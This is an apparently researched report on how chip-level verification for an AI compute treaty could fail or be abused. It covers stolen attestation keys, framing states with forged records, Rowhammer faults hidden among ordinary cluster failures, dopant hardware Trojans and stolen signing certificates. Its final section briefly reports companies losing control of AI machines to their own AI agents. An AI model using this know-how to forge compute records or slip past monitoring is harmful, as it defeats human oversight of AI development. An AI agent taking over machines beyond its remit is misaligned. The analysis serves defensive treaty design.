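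The forger might need only one key for a smaller lie, such as a signed report that a registered chip was running unapproved software, which might be enough to start an inquiry. But the real chip would still be sending its own reports. If the verifier sent the chip one random number and received two different signed answers, the obvious explanation would be a copied key. To avoid this, the forger would have to block the genuine answer, which requires control of the state's network or a position on the verifier's staff. A corrupt staff member with a stolen key would be especially dangerous, because they could replace the real report with a false one.

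The forger also can't easily fake old logs. If the chips have already given the verifier hashes of their logs, a forged log for last month won't match the earlier hash.

Lee, Jung and colleagues considered employees of cloud providers and an institution's IT administrators as possible thieves. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* adds that an attacker could insert the interposer in the supply chain. A thief who obtained a manufacturer's signing keys would not need to attack individual chips.

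In the post, the Ritual employee calls an interposer attack "loud" because someone has to bring in the equipment, get past guards, install it on a running system and collect the data. That should leave badge records, camera footage and an unexplained outage. But a passive interposer only records signals, so the processor may look the same as before once the thief has removed it. The employee is more worried about governments that compel a cloud company to cooperate in secret. A state that rents machines abroad might then never learn that anyone had opened them.

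### Making a registered chip appear elsewhere

A framer who uses a stolen key to fake a registered chip's location wouldn't need an AI chip abroad. An ordinary computer there could answer the verifier's messages, because signing takes very little computing power.

This works only if the verifier accepts answers from outside the declared site and mistakes the second answer for the real chip's. An inspector could test whether that answer came from the real chip by going to the hall and sending the same chip a new random number. If both the chip in the rack and the computer abroad answer, the key exists in two places.

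A cheating state could produce the same result by extracting a key from its own chip, leaving a cheap device in the hall to sign with that key, and moving the real chip to a secret site. So the inspector has to find out which signer is the real chip, perhaps by giving the device in the hall a heavy computation that only a real AI chip could finish in time. If the real chip is where it should be and the other signer is an ordinary computer, the state has gained nothing from the duplicate, and framing becomes the more likely explanation.

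The Nvidia result suggests another version of this lie, though nobody appears to have tried it. A framer could buy a few genuine Nvidia chips, steal the key of one main processor in the state's data center, and use it to sign a report placing the new chips inside the state's server. A declared hall would then seem to contain undeclared AI chips. Inspectors would find that the chips in the hall matched the register, but the state would still have to answer the suspicion that it had removed the extra ones before the inspection. Its best evidence would be power readings and the record of who entered the hall.

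### Leaking a key so that honest chips fail

The framer might only need to prove that it has the key, without signing anything incriminating. To show that their 2021 attack worked, Buhren and Krachenfels used the stolen keys to produce valid signatures over the title of their paper, and published them. If someone did that with a key from a treaty chip, the verifier could no longer trust the chip's reports and would have to revoke the key (declare it invalid). The chip would then fail attestation although nothing was wrong with it.

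The harm depends on how quickly the state can get the chip accepted again. AMD's older attestation keys can't be revoked, according to Buhren and Krachenfels. Its newer ones come from a secret fixed in the chip, so an update doesn't help once a thief has that secret. The state would have to replace the chip or have it checked some other way.

A better route is an endorsement, designed by Intel, with which the owner of a data center vouches that it controls a particular Intel processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity and makes the old endorsements invalid, so reports forged under the old identity no longer pass verification. When the Ritual employee's post appeared in 2026, Intel hadn't yet released the tools for this, and no one had announced an equivalent for AMD. Until the reset, such an endorsement could make a theft worse for the state, because the state would have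 confirmed in advance that the stolen identity was its own.

Revoking one key would hardly matter in a site with 100,000 chips. A bigger danger is that the verifier stops trusting the whole chip model, because a method that works on one chip probably works on all of them. The framer could cause this without access to the inspected state's chips, by buying a chip of the same model, extracting its key at home and publishing the proof. If the verifier then rejected reports from every chip of that model, all 100,000 would go unverified. After 29 days, the unverified time would exceed 8 percent of the site's yearly chip-hours, the level at which the site can no longer clear itself.

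A sensible verifier would be reluctant to go that far and would know that the state hadn't caused the problem. But it would still have no good evidence of what the chips were doing, and a cheating state might use that gap. If only one of the two main parties relied on the affected chip model, the other would have a motive to cause such a gap and insist that the verifier take it seriously.

Blockchain networks' responses to the 2025 experiments suggest how a verifier might react. According to the Ritual employee's post, each network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Chuang and colleagues also report a move toward checking that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only processors on an approved list. At Secret Network, machines in Microsoft's cloud can join automatically, while others must be on the approved list or be voted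 in. An honest operator with a genuine chip may therefore have to wait for approval because someone else showed how to steal a key.

A treaty's chip register would already serve as its approved list. That stops outsiders from using keys from unlisted chips, but it makes the keys of listed chips more valuable to steal.

### When a cheating state claims theft

A cheating state can respond to a genuine signed record of a forbidden run by claiming that someone stole the key, and the published experiments make this believable. It can even prepare the excuse in advance by extracting a key from one of its own chips and leaking it anonymously. Copying a key with an interposer may leave no mark on the chip, so it may be impossible to tell when the theft happened, and the state can date it just before any record that incriminates it.

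An incriminating signature may be weaker evidence than it seems even if framing is rare, because cheats try not to leave such records and framers set out to create them. As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 1,000 states cheat and one in ten of the cheats leaves an incriminating signed record, while framers target two of the 1,000 and succeed in planting such a record both times. The verifier would then receive two records from cheats and two from framers, so any one record would be as likely to come from a framer as from a cheat, even though cheating is ten times as common as framing.

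A treaty could hold a state responsible for everything its chips sign until it reports a stolen key. This would stop a cheating state from disowning old records when inspectors find them, but it would also punish an honest state that had missed a theft designed to go undetected. A milder rule would require the state to hand over the chip when it claims a key was stolen. That would help with the 2026 attack on AMD processors, which alters the chip permanently, but much less with an interposer. Some signature schemes can also prevent a key stolen today from signing records for earlier periods.

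The same doubt applies to reports in the state's favor. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that a valid signature was no longer enough to prove that a report came from an authentic AMD system. A framed state might produce a year of clean attestations from its chips, but it had the best opportunity to copy their keys, so it could have signed those reports itself. To prove its innocence, it would need evidence that doesn't depend on the keys, such as unbroken seals, power readings the verifier collected itself, and the chips themselves.

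## Deliberate hardware faults and the ordinary failure rate of AI clusters

A framer who can't steal a signing key can still try to make a compliant state's chips fail. In published experiments, researchers crashed machines with an ordinary program, without opening the case. But large AI clusters break down dozens of times a day without sabotage, so a verifier would have to distinguish sabotage from many ordinary failures.

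### Locking a processor with its own safety check

Computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in rows of cells. If a program reads the same rows over and over at high speed, charge can leak from neighboring rows until some of their bits change. Researchers call this Rowhammer.

In 2017, Jang, Lee and colleagues used Rowhammer against Intel's secure enclaves in *SGX-Bomb*. Intel's processors checked enclave data for changes whenever they read it back from memory. They locked up completely if they found an unexpected change, because Intel's designers had treated any such change as physical tampering. Jang and colleagues ran a program in their own enclave and corrupted that enclave's memory. On a desktop computer with standard settings, the earliest lockup came after 283 seconds. The machine then ignored its keyboard and network connection until it was fully powered down.

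The attack needed only an ordinary user account that could run an enclave, which a cloud customer could have. It did not require administrator rights or physical access. The enclave also hid the attack by preventing the machine's owner from inspecting the program or seeing the unusual memory activity that normally reveals Rowhammer.

This would let a framer cause a failure but not forge a record. Jang and colleagues could cause the lockup by flipping any bit in up to 128 megabytes of protected memory, whereas rewriting a record requires flipping particular bits. The lockup also wouldn't incriminate anyone by itself. The processor couldn't distinguish corruption by software from physical tampering, and it worked normally after the power-down, so an inspector would have no broken part to examine.

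Intel replied that the cause was vulnerable memory. Error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits so that it can repair small errors, makes the attack harder. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two, but Jang and colleagues point out that detecting an error it can't correct would still trigger the lockup. They suggest switching off only the enclaves and leaving the rest of the machine running. That would help a cloud company, but a treaty chip that relied on an enclave would still stop attesting. They also suggest identifying the enclave that caused the damage, which would help a framed state more, though they expect it to add hardware costs and false positives.

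### Bit flips in Nvidia GPUs

Most AI training takes place on graphics processing units (GPUs) with their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first Rowhammer attack on one of these GPUs, an Nvidia A6000. They produced only eight bit flips across the four sections of memory they attacked, but a single flip cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56 and 80 percent. The damage is so large because, in the 16-bit number format they attacked, changing one particular bit can multiply a small number by 65,536.

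The attacker in this experiment had to run an ordinary program on a GPU shared with the victim, with ECC switched off. Some cloud companies let customers switch ECC off because it slows the GPU and takes up memory. A state training a large model on its own chips would have little reason to share them with strangers, so a framer would probably need to slip code into one of the state's own jobs.

ECC stopped GPUHammer, and Nvidia recommended it as the main defense. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later overcame it. With ECC off, the new attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia models, including the A6000, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error crashed the GPU and forced a reset. At the usual recovery time in a cloud data center, the machine would be out of service for about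 five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, the GPU's records listed it as defective and eligible for replacement.

Lin and colleagues worry that customers could use this to get free replacements. A saboteur might also find it useful, because a chip that qualifies for a warranty claim doesn't look sabotaged. But such a chip doesn't suggest cheating either, so a saboteur who wants to frame a state has to make the failures happen at suspicious times or on suspicious machines.

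GPUThor also gave attackers administrator control of the GPU's host computer, even with ECC on. The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. Three other attacks since GPUHammer had achieved such control without getting past ECC. An intruder with administrator control could start forbidden work or change records before a chip signs them. If a treaty chip kept its count of operations in ordinary GPU memory, the intruder could raise the count and let the chip sign the false total. A counter in a separate, well-protected processor should be out of reach. Whether a memory attack can produce a believable forged record therefore depends mostly on where the designers store the record.

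For now, the chips that matter most to a treaty seem safe from these attacks. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the GPUs they tested that use high-bandwidth memory, the type in Nvidia's H100 and other large training chips, though they expect others to build on the method. Nvidia's data-center GPUs since the A100 can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which limits the disruption. A sudden rise in corrected errors might alert an operator to an attack, but the error counter on the GPUs in the GPUThor experiment became unreliable after a few thousand errors.

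### How often clusters fail without sabotage

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. It attributes about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day.

The rate is so high because the chips exchange results at every training step, so a single failure can stop them all. Even very reliable parts can cause trouble at this scale. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a network link that lasts five years on average. In a cluster with 100,000 such links, one fails about every 26 minutes.

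Other sources roughly agree with Meta's figure. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, repeats an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 480 GPUs, with hardware problems almost every week. At Meta's rate, a cluster of that size would have one or two interruptions a week.

Meta's more recent figures are harder to reconcile. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs in each server, that would be about 29 a day at 100,000 GPUs. But the paper also reports one failure every 18 minutes at that scale, which is 80 a day. The larger cluster spans several buildings and needs more network equipment, which may explain part of the difference.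 A verifier that used one of these figures as its baseline could be wrong by a factor of almost three, so it would need failure records from the site itself.

Such a record would be more reliable for identifying which part failed than for explaining why. Meta's engineers classified only seven of the 678 interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job as "unknown". The largest group, 155, came from faults in the GPUs' memory. If someone found a way to flip bits in that memory, the resulting crashes would probably be put in the same group. The engineers also deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a diagnostic tool, which identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. Such a tool would help an investigator find the sabotaged machine quickly, but it isn't designed to determine whether a fault was deliberate.

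Failures in AI clusters often leave no broken part to study. *Leto* (2026) reports that in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, engineers resolved 22.7 percent of failures by restarting on the same hardware. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs where the share was 73 percent. An attack that leaves the machine in working order would therefore not stand out for lack of a broken part.

### Rare soft errors and less rare wrong answers

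Baker and colleagues describe hardware errors as very rare, which seems to contradict Meta's experience. They cite studies that found up to 30 "soft" memory errors per billion hours of device operation. A soft error, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, is temporary and doesn't damage the hardware. A site with 100,000 chips accumulates 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so at 30 errors per billion hours it would have one about every two weeks. Meta's rate is about 650 times higher.

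Meta's rate counts everything that stops a job, including worn-out parts, bad cables, software bugs and unplanned maintenance, but a soft error usually stops nothing because ECC corrects it while the job continues. In these studies, "device" may mean a single memory component, and an AI chip has many. With 40 components per chip, the site would have about three soft errors a day, still far fewer than 47 interruptions.

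Baker and colleagues cite the low rate because they want the verifier to repeat some of a state's computations and compare the results. For that purpose, the relevant errors are wrong answers that a chip gives without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. These are more common than the soft-error figure suggests. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed six of its Llama 3 interruptions on silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. At Meta's rate, 100,000 chips would have about one such interruption every day and a half, counting only the cases that Meta noticed.

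Silent corruption could make an honest state look dishonest. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating any computation that gives a large discrepancy. If the error occurred on the verifier's own computer, repeating the computation will remove the discrepancy. But if it occurred during the state's original run, every repeat will give the same result, which will differ from the one the state reported.

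An isolated disagreement of this kind can also be a sign of cheating. Baker and colleagues warn of "gluing", in which a state presents pieces of different training runs as one continuous run. The verifier would find discrepancies only where the pieces meet. A silent error in an honest run could also leave one bad stretch between two good ones, and a framer able to flip bits in the state's chips could cause such an error deliberately.

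An investigator could probably tell a silent error from a glued run by looking at how much of the model changed. In one case Salpekar and colleagues describe, 32 neighboring numbers in a model with two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Gluing on a different training run would change almost all of the numbers. But this comparison only works if the state saved a snapshot soon after the error, because further training spreads the damage through the model. Even then, the snapshot wouldn't show whether a bad chip or a saboteur caused the error.

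### What a framer would gain from extra faults

If a saboteur added five faults a day to the site's usual 47, and each one stopped an eight-chip server from reporting for a whole day, about 350,000 chip-hours a year would be unaccounted for. That is 0.04 percent of the site's total, far below the 8 percent at which a forbidden run can no longer be ruled out.

The saboteur could do much more by stopping the whole job each time. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs can take up to ten minutes. At ten minutes each, five extra stops a day would idle the site for 50 minutes, or 3.5 percent of the day, and 12 would idle it for just over 8 percent. But the 47 ordinary stops would already idle it for almost eight hours a day. If the verifier couldn't confirm that the chips were idle during these stops, the site would fail the accounting test without any sabotage.

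Power readings should show whether GPUs were really idle during a stall. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes swings of tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs pause or restart together. Salpekar and colleagues have developed a method that cuts each stall to about three minutes by restarting only the affected part of the job. With good power records, a framer therefore gains little by creating idle time. The faults would have to raise suspicion in some other way, perhaps by always interrupting the records of the same project.

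### Finding five extra faults among 47

The verifier could look for sabotage by counting faults. An unexplained rise would give an honest state grounds to ask for an investigation before anyone reaches a verdict.

Even without sabotage, the number of faults will vary from day to day. If faults are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is the square root of the expected number, or about 6.9 for 47 faults. Five extra faults would raise the count by 0.7 standard deviations, so they would not stand out in a single day's count.

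Over 30 days, the verifier expects 1,410 faults with a standard deviation of about 38. The saboteur has added 150 by then, which is four standard deviations. A rise that large would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 10,000. In general, the number of standard deviations by which the total exceeds its expected value is

a × √t / √b

where a is the number of faults added per day, b is the normal number per day, and t is the number of days. The saboteur's faults add up in proportion to the time, while the random variation grows only with its square root. A patient saboteur can still stay hidden for a long time. At one extra fault a day, it would take about two years to reach four standard deviations.

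Sorting the faults by type makes the test more sensitive. GPU memory caused about 23 percent of interruptions at Meta, and the same share here would be 11 of the 47 each day. If all five added faults were memory faults, the count of memory faults would be four standard deviations above its expected value in about a week. The verifier must allow for the number of fault types it checks, because each additional type increases the chance that at least one will look abnormal by coincidence.

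### Why real faults weaken the test

Accidental faults often have a common cause. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced all 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers, and a growing number of storage failures to a single firmware bug. One bad server or faulty update can therefore produce a burst of faults that looks like a sabotage campaign.

If all 47 daily faults came in independent groups of five, the standard deviation over 30 days would rise from 38 to about 84. The saboteur's 150 extra faults would equal only 1.8 standard deviations, and the verifier would need about 150 days of data for the excess to reach four. If the verifier kept the old alarm level of 1,560 faults in 30 days, an honest site would exceed it by chance roughly once every two years. Only some real faults cluster this strongly, so the true figures probably lie between these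 and the figures for independent faults.

The verifier can recover some of the lost sensitivity by counting faulty servers instead of faults, so that a server that fails five times because of one bad chip counts once. But a saboteur could then hide by attacking the same few servers repeatedly so that they look defective. If the state replaces those servers and the faults continue on healthy replacements, a bad chip becomes a much less likely explanation.

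Slow changes are harder to deal with. Chips age, software changes and a hot summer may strain the cooling. If the normal rate rises by a tenth, the site has about five more faults a day, the same increase the saboteur would cause. With a longer record, the verifier would be more certain that the rate had risen but still wouldn't know why. If the saboteur starts on the day the site opens, everyone could also mistake the extra faults for part of the normal rate.

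### Convicting on a single alarm

All of this protection depends on the framer needing many faults. If one alarm is enough to find a state guilty under the treaty, the framer needs to cause only one fault, and no one could detect it by counting on a day with 47 others.

No sensible treaty would treat every crash as a violation, but it might treat a rarer event that way, such as a chip's tamper response erasing its keys. If one in every 1,000 ordinary faults set off that response, a compliant site with 47 faults a day would have a false alarm about every three weeks. The parties would need to measure this rate before agreeing to the rule. Even if the rate were close to zero, a single alarm would show only that something unusual had happened, which could be sabotage rather than a violation.

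If the verifier waited for more alarms, a cheating state could hide some computing behind faked faults, but not much if each fault hid only one server. Five extra faults a day would hide 350,000 chip-hours a year, the same as the saboteur's faults would and far short of the 70 million that the forbidden run needs. Under the draft treaty's lower limit of 10²⁴, five a day would hide half of a forbidden run in a year, so the parties would have to tolerate fewer unexplained faults or check each one more closely.

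## Tampering before delivery through altered chips and stolen manufacturer keys

An attacker who alters a chip before delivery doesn't have to get past the inspected state's guards, because the state will install the chip itself. With stolen manufacturer keys, an attacker may never need to touch the chip. Attackers have already used such keys to sign malware. Altered chips are known mostly from research, but that research is good enough to worry a state that buys its chips abroad.

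### A Trojan with no extra parts

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Most early research designs added circuits, and a microscope can find the extra wires. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a Trojan that adds no circuits.

Transistors work because the manufacturer "dopes" the silicon with traces of other elements, which make some regions carry negative charge (n-type) and others positive charge (p-type). Becker and colleagues switched a few regions to the opposite type. Their simplest example is an inverter, a pair of transistors that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The switch permanently connects one transistor to the power supply and prevents the other from connecting to ground, so the inverter always outputs 1. Its wires and transistor shapes stay the same.

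They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts the contents of one 128-bit register with a key held in another. The Trojan freezes the whole key and all but n bits of the other register, so someone who knows the frozen values has to try only 2ⁿ possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸. With n = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can handle. The output still passed the standard statistical tests for randomness. This version changes four transistors in each of 224 storage cells, fewer than 900 in all.

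Intel's design also tests itself at every power-up by comparing a 32-bit checksum of its output with a stored value. To pass this test, the attacker can search in simulation for frozen values that give the right checksum, which takes about two billion tries on average. The test still catches ordinary defects, so it doesn't arouse suspicion by never failing.

In their other example, Becker and colleagues altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that its power use would reveal the secret key to anyone who knew the pattern. The circuit still produced correct outputs, so testing them would not expose the change. They worked with layouts and simulations and do not describe a manufactured chip.

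The random number Trojan would probably be more useful to a framer. A chip that creates its own attestation key uses random numbers to generate it. If the key comes from a single weakened number, the framer can try every possible value on its own computers and compare the results with the chip's public key. This would give the framer a copy of the key without the physical access that WireTap and TEE.fail required. A key made from several numbers would take longer to find, but the framer could offset this by freezing more bits.

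If all 100,000 chips at a site had the same Trojan with n = 32, the verifier might notice duplicate keys. The chips would draw from only 4.3 billion possible numbers, so on average about one pair would end up with the same key, which would practically never happen with a sound generator. But this check would not help if the framer altered only ten chips.

### What inspectors can see

To inspect a chip for Trojans, engineers usually strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the design. Becker and colleagues argued that this wouldn't reveal their Trojan because the images don't normally show the type of doping. Comparing the chip with a trusted example wouldn't help either, since nobody could be sure the example was clean.

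They were too pessimistic about microscopes. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, stripped a test chip down to the layer where the wires meet the silicon. An electron microscope could then distinguish all the doping combinations the Trojan uses. However, inspectors may need up to 16 times as many images of this layer as of a layer of metal wiring.

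*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test. The researchers already had finished chips, so they changed the design files instead and checked whether an algorithm could spot the differences. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the algorithm found 37 of 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, which had the smallest features and where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells (small standard circuits). The algorithm also wrongly flagged about 500 of the more than 1.5 million cells it examined.

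Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and much finer features than any of those chips. Even at the same error rate, examining a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false positives, and a suspicious verifier might mistake some of them for tampering by the inspected state. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only selected components, such as the security module. That would make the work manageable, but inspectors would miss a Trojan elsewhere, such as in the circuits that supply the module's measurements.

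Other researchers are trying to inspect chips without destroying them. In *Trojan-D2*, Parvin, Goli and colleagues (2023) propose a non-invasive method that probes a chip with light, using designs for a 28-nanometer process. *Trojan Awakener* describes how to find dormant Trojans in programmable chips with laser imaging, without triggering them. Attackers can insert Trojans into such chips even after delivery, so this detection method could matter for network taps and other monitoring devices built from them.

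### Aiming at one country and choosing the moment

A chip factory prints its patterns with masks, which work like stencils. If someone altered the masks for a popular chip, the Trojan would reach every customer, possibly including the framer's own country. To target one country, the factory would have to run a separate batch with altered masks, and someone would have to steer that batch to the right buyer. Assigning chips to buyers at random, as Aarne and Petrie recommend, would make this much harder, but it can't help when a chip has only one market, as with the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China.

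Making a chip raise an alarm at a chosen time is harder. The dopant Trojan has no trigger and is active from the moment the chip is switched on. An earlier design altered the doping to make a chip wear out sooner, but Becker and colleagues note that it is hard to predict when such a chip will fail. Trojans with extra circuits can wait for a signal. Becker and colleagues cite one that gave an outsider complete control of a processor after the processor received a particular network message. But an attacker has to add that Trojan during design. A factory that receives only the finished layout would struggle to find room for the extra circuits, and a microscope would probably reveal them.

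The weakened random number generator avoids this problem because the framer forges the record outside the chip and can choose when to do it. They could work out the key soon after delivery and sign a false record a year later, perhaps just before a summit. They would still have to get the record to the verifier and block the chip's genuine reports, as with any stolen attestation key.

Keeping monitoring devices off the internet would stop some triggers, but not a Trojan that counts days. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping the devices offline partly because the verifier could otherwise easily message many of them at once, which could help with sabotage.

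### Stolen certificates in Stuxnet and the Nvidia breach

Software companies sign their programs for much the same reason that a chip signs its reports. A driver, for example, is a program that lets the operating system control hardware, and Windows checks a driver's signature against a certificate that ties the signing key to a company.

The makers of Stuxnet used stolen manufacturer keys to get their malware past Windows. In January 2010, someone signed one of its drivers with a key belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. Security researchers publicly identified Stuxnet in June. VeriSign, which had issued the key's certificate, revoked it on 16 July, almost six months after the signing. The next day, researchers identified another Stuxnet driver, signed with a key from a different Taiwanese company, JMicron. VeriSign revoked that certificate on 22 July.

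Stuxnet's signatures were mathematically valid, but they proved only that the signer could use Realtek's and JMicron's keys. Investigators didn't conclude that either company had written the malware, since neither had an obvious reason to attack Iranian centrifuges. An inspected state accused of an illegal training run would find it harder to clear itself, because it would have a plausible reason to cheat.

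In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and later leaked two of its code-signing certificates and their keys. By early March, researchers were finding malware signed with them, including tools for controlling other people's computers. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with old certificates so that old hardware would keep working. Administrators could set a separate policy to block these drivers, but not all of them would, so the misuse has no clear end date.

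These keys signed software and didn't certify the identity of Nvidia's chips. A theft of treaty keys could do more damage, depending on which keys the thief got. With the key that signs firmware, a framer could make altered firmware look like an official update. If they also found a way to install it on the state's machines, the state might appear to have tampered with its own chips.

A framer with the key that certifies new chips could invent chips. For example, the verifier might start receiving valid answers from 200 unregistered chips that appear to be in the inspected state, which might look like a secret data center. The manufacturer's production records should show that it never made them. As a stronger safeguard, the manufacturer could publish each certificate in a log that nobody can edit unnoticed, and the verifier could ignore any chip missing from the log. The framer would then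 have to add the invented chips to the log, where the manufacturer could spot them.

If a treaty key stayed in use as long after its theft as the Realtek key did, the verifier would have almost six months of records to recheck. Revoking the key wouldn't show which of those records were false.

### Secrets that the supplier keeps

A published log is no protection if the manufacturer is doing the framing, or if a government forces it to help, because the manufacturer can add the invented chips to the log. It may also have kept copies of real chips' secrets.

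Each Intel processor that supports SGX enclaves leaves the factory with two secrets burned into it. Intel keeps a copy of one, the root provisioning key, so that the processor can later prove to Intel that it is genuine. The other, the root seal key, protects data the customer stores, and Intel says it tries to erase every trace of that key. The certified key that the TEE.fail researchers extracted ultimately depends on the root provisioning key, so someone with access to Intel's copies could probably compute such keys for many processors without opening any servers. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

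A supplier can avoid the problem by letting each chip create its own key and collecting only the public half. But the customer then has to trust the chip's random number generator, which Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken. Baker and colleagues say that creating secret keys is an open problem when nobody trusts the chip's designer. They also worry that a designer could abuse its usual authority to sign firmware updates, and suggest that the parties need a secure way to revoke the designer's keys.

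### China's complaint about the H20

China has already accused a supplier of hiding controls in AI chips. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over "backdoor" risks in the H20 and demanded an explanation and supporting material (Fortune, 2025). The regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down its chips was mature (TRT World, 2025). The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume.

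Such a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains. Nvidia immediately denied that its chips have backdoors for remote access or control, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

Nvidia followed with a longer public reply. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a hidden control would help hackers and compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It distinguishes hidden controls from optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone's remote wipe, and describes a hardwired kill switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

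The reply contains no technical evidence that an outsider could check, and such evidence would be hard to provide, since proving there is no backdoor means examining everything. But the regulator's claim also relied on what American experts had reportedly said, which does not show that an H20 contains a backdoor.

Nvidia's argument counts against treaty designs in which chips ruin themselves when they detect tampering. That response would be a kill switch that the owner can't control, even if the owner's government had agreed to it. If an American chip later raised an alarm, China could also point to the dispute to explain it, whether or not China had cheated.

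### Checking chips on the way to the data center

The most direct defense is to take some chips at random from each shipment and dismantle them. If a fraction p of the chips is altered and inspectors examine n of them without ever missing a Trojan, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips have been altered, inspectors who test 300 chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. The tests would destroy about $9 million worth of hardware at $30,000 per chip, a price Baker and colleagues use for the H100. A site with 100,000 chips could afford that, and the tests should catch a supplier that altered 1,000 of them.

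If only ten of the 100,000 chips were altered, which may be enough to frame a state, the same 300 checks would have about a 3 percent chance of finding one. To raise that chance to 95 percent, inspectors would have to destroy nearly 26,000 chips, worth almost $780 million.

Inspectors are more likely to find a Trojan after an alarm, because they know which chips raised it and can dismantle all of them. Finding a dopant Trojan would greatly help an honest state that bought its chips abroad, because the doping pattern forms in the factory and the state couldn't have added it after delivery. Iran made a related argument about contaminated imported parts, which a later section covers. The defense is weaker for a state that makes its own chips or could have swapped in altered ones. Dismantling the chips destroys the evidence, so both sides should watch the inspection, and the state should keep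 some untouched chips from the same batch. Finding nothing wouldn't prove the state guilty, since inspectors can miss a Trojan.

Inspectors also need a trustworthy design to compare the chips with. Baker and colleagues want designers to disclose the relevant parts, and they suggest that leaks and theft may already have reduced the value of keeping them secret. A match between chip and design is good evidence that the factory changed nothing, but the designer could have put a backdoor in the published design, so experts would have to check the design for backdoors too.

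Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and stripping them is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by taking many copies of a chip and stripping each to a different layer. That works well if every copy has the same Trojan. If only ten chips in 100,000 are altered, inspectors would find the Trojan only if they picked one of the ten and happened to strip it to the layer where the Trojan shows.

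Monitoring devices from several suppliers can check one another, as with Cankaya's network taps. This is harder for the AI chips themselves. A state can't buy an H100 from a second designer, and competing designers often use the same manufacturer, TSMC. Someone inside TSMC could alter chips from more than one designer.

The parties could also monitor the chips from the factory to the data center, using numbered seals, cameras and inspectors. Nuclear arms control has used similar monitoring. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the exits of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) estimates that inspecting data centers where companies train large AI models would cost about the same as, or less than, the inspections states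 accepted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Monitored custody makes it harder to swap chips in a warehouse or fit an interposer during shipping, but it doesn't protect against a Trojan that was in the chip before the first seal went on. To guard against that, inspectors would have to monitor production, including the masks, and few chipmakers would want a rival government's inspectors there.

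The inspected state's staff also need to notice any broken seal when a crate arrives, so that they can reject the shipment. If they notice it only after installing the chips, the verifier may suspect that they broke the seal themselves. It would therefore be safer for the state to open every crate with the verifier's inspectors present.

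## Insiders, intruders and AI agents inside computing clusters

An unauthorized run requires no stolen key or altered chip, because the forbidden computing actually takes place. No state has yet been held responsible for such a run, but companies have similarly lost control of their AI machines to an employee, to criminals and, in July 2026, to their own AI agents.

### The ByteDance intern

In the summer of 2024, the performance of a model in training at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, fluctuated, and engineers couldn't find out why, according to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*. ByteDance blamed an intern, the doctoral student Tian Keyu. In an internal notice that November, it alleged that he had written and altered code in June and July to attack a research project's training jobs because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources.

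The date when the engineers first suspected sabotage isn't public. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August, so they may have mistaken the errors for ordinary faults for anywhere from a few weeks to most of the summer. An anonymous commenter quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* claimed that the sabotage went on for several months, but nobody has confirmed this. There were also online rumors that it involved 8,000 GPUs and caused millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called these "seriously exaggerated", according to Insurance Journal (2024), and said the damage was limited to one research project.

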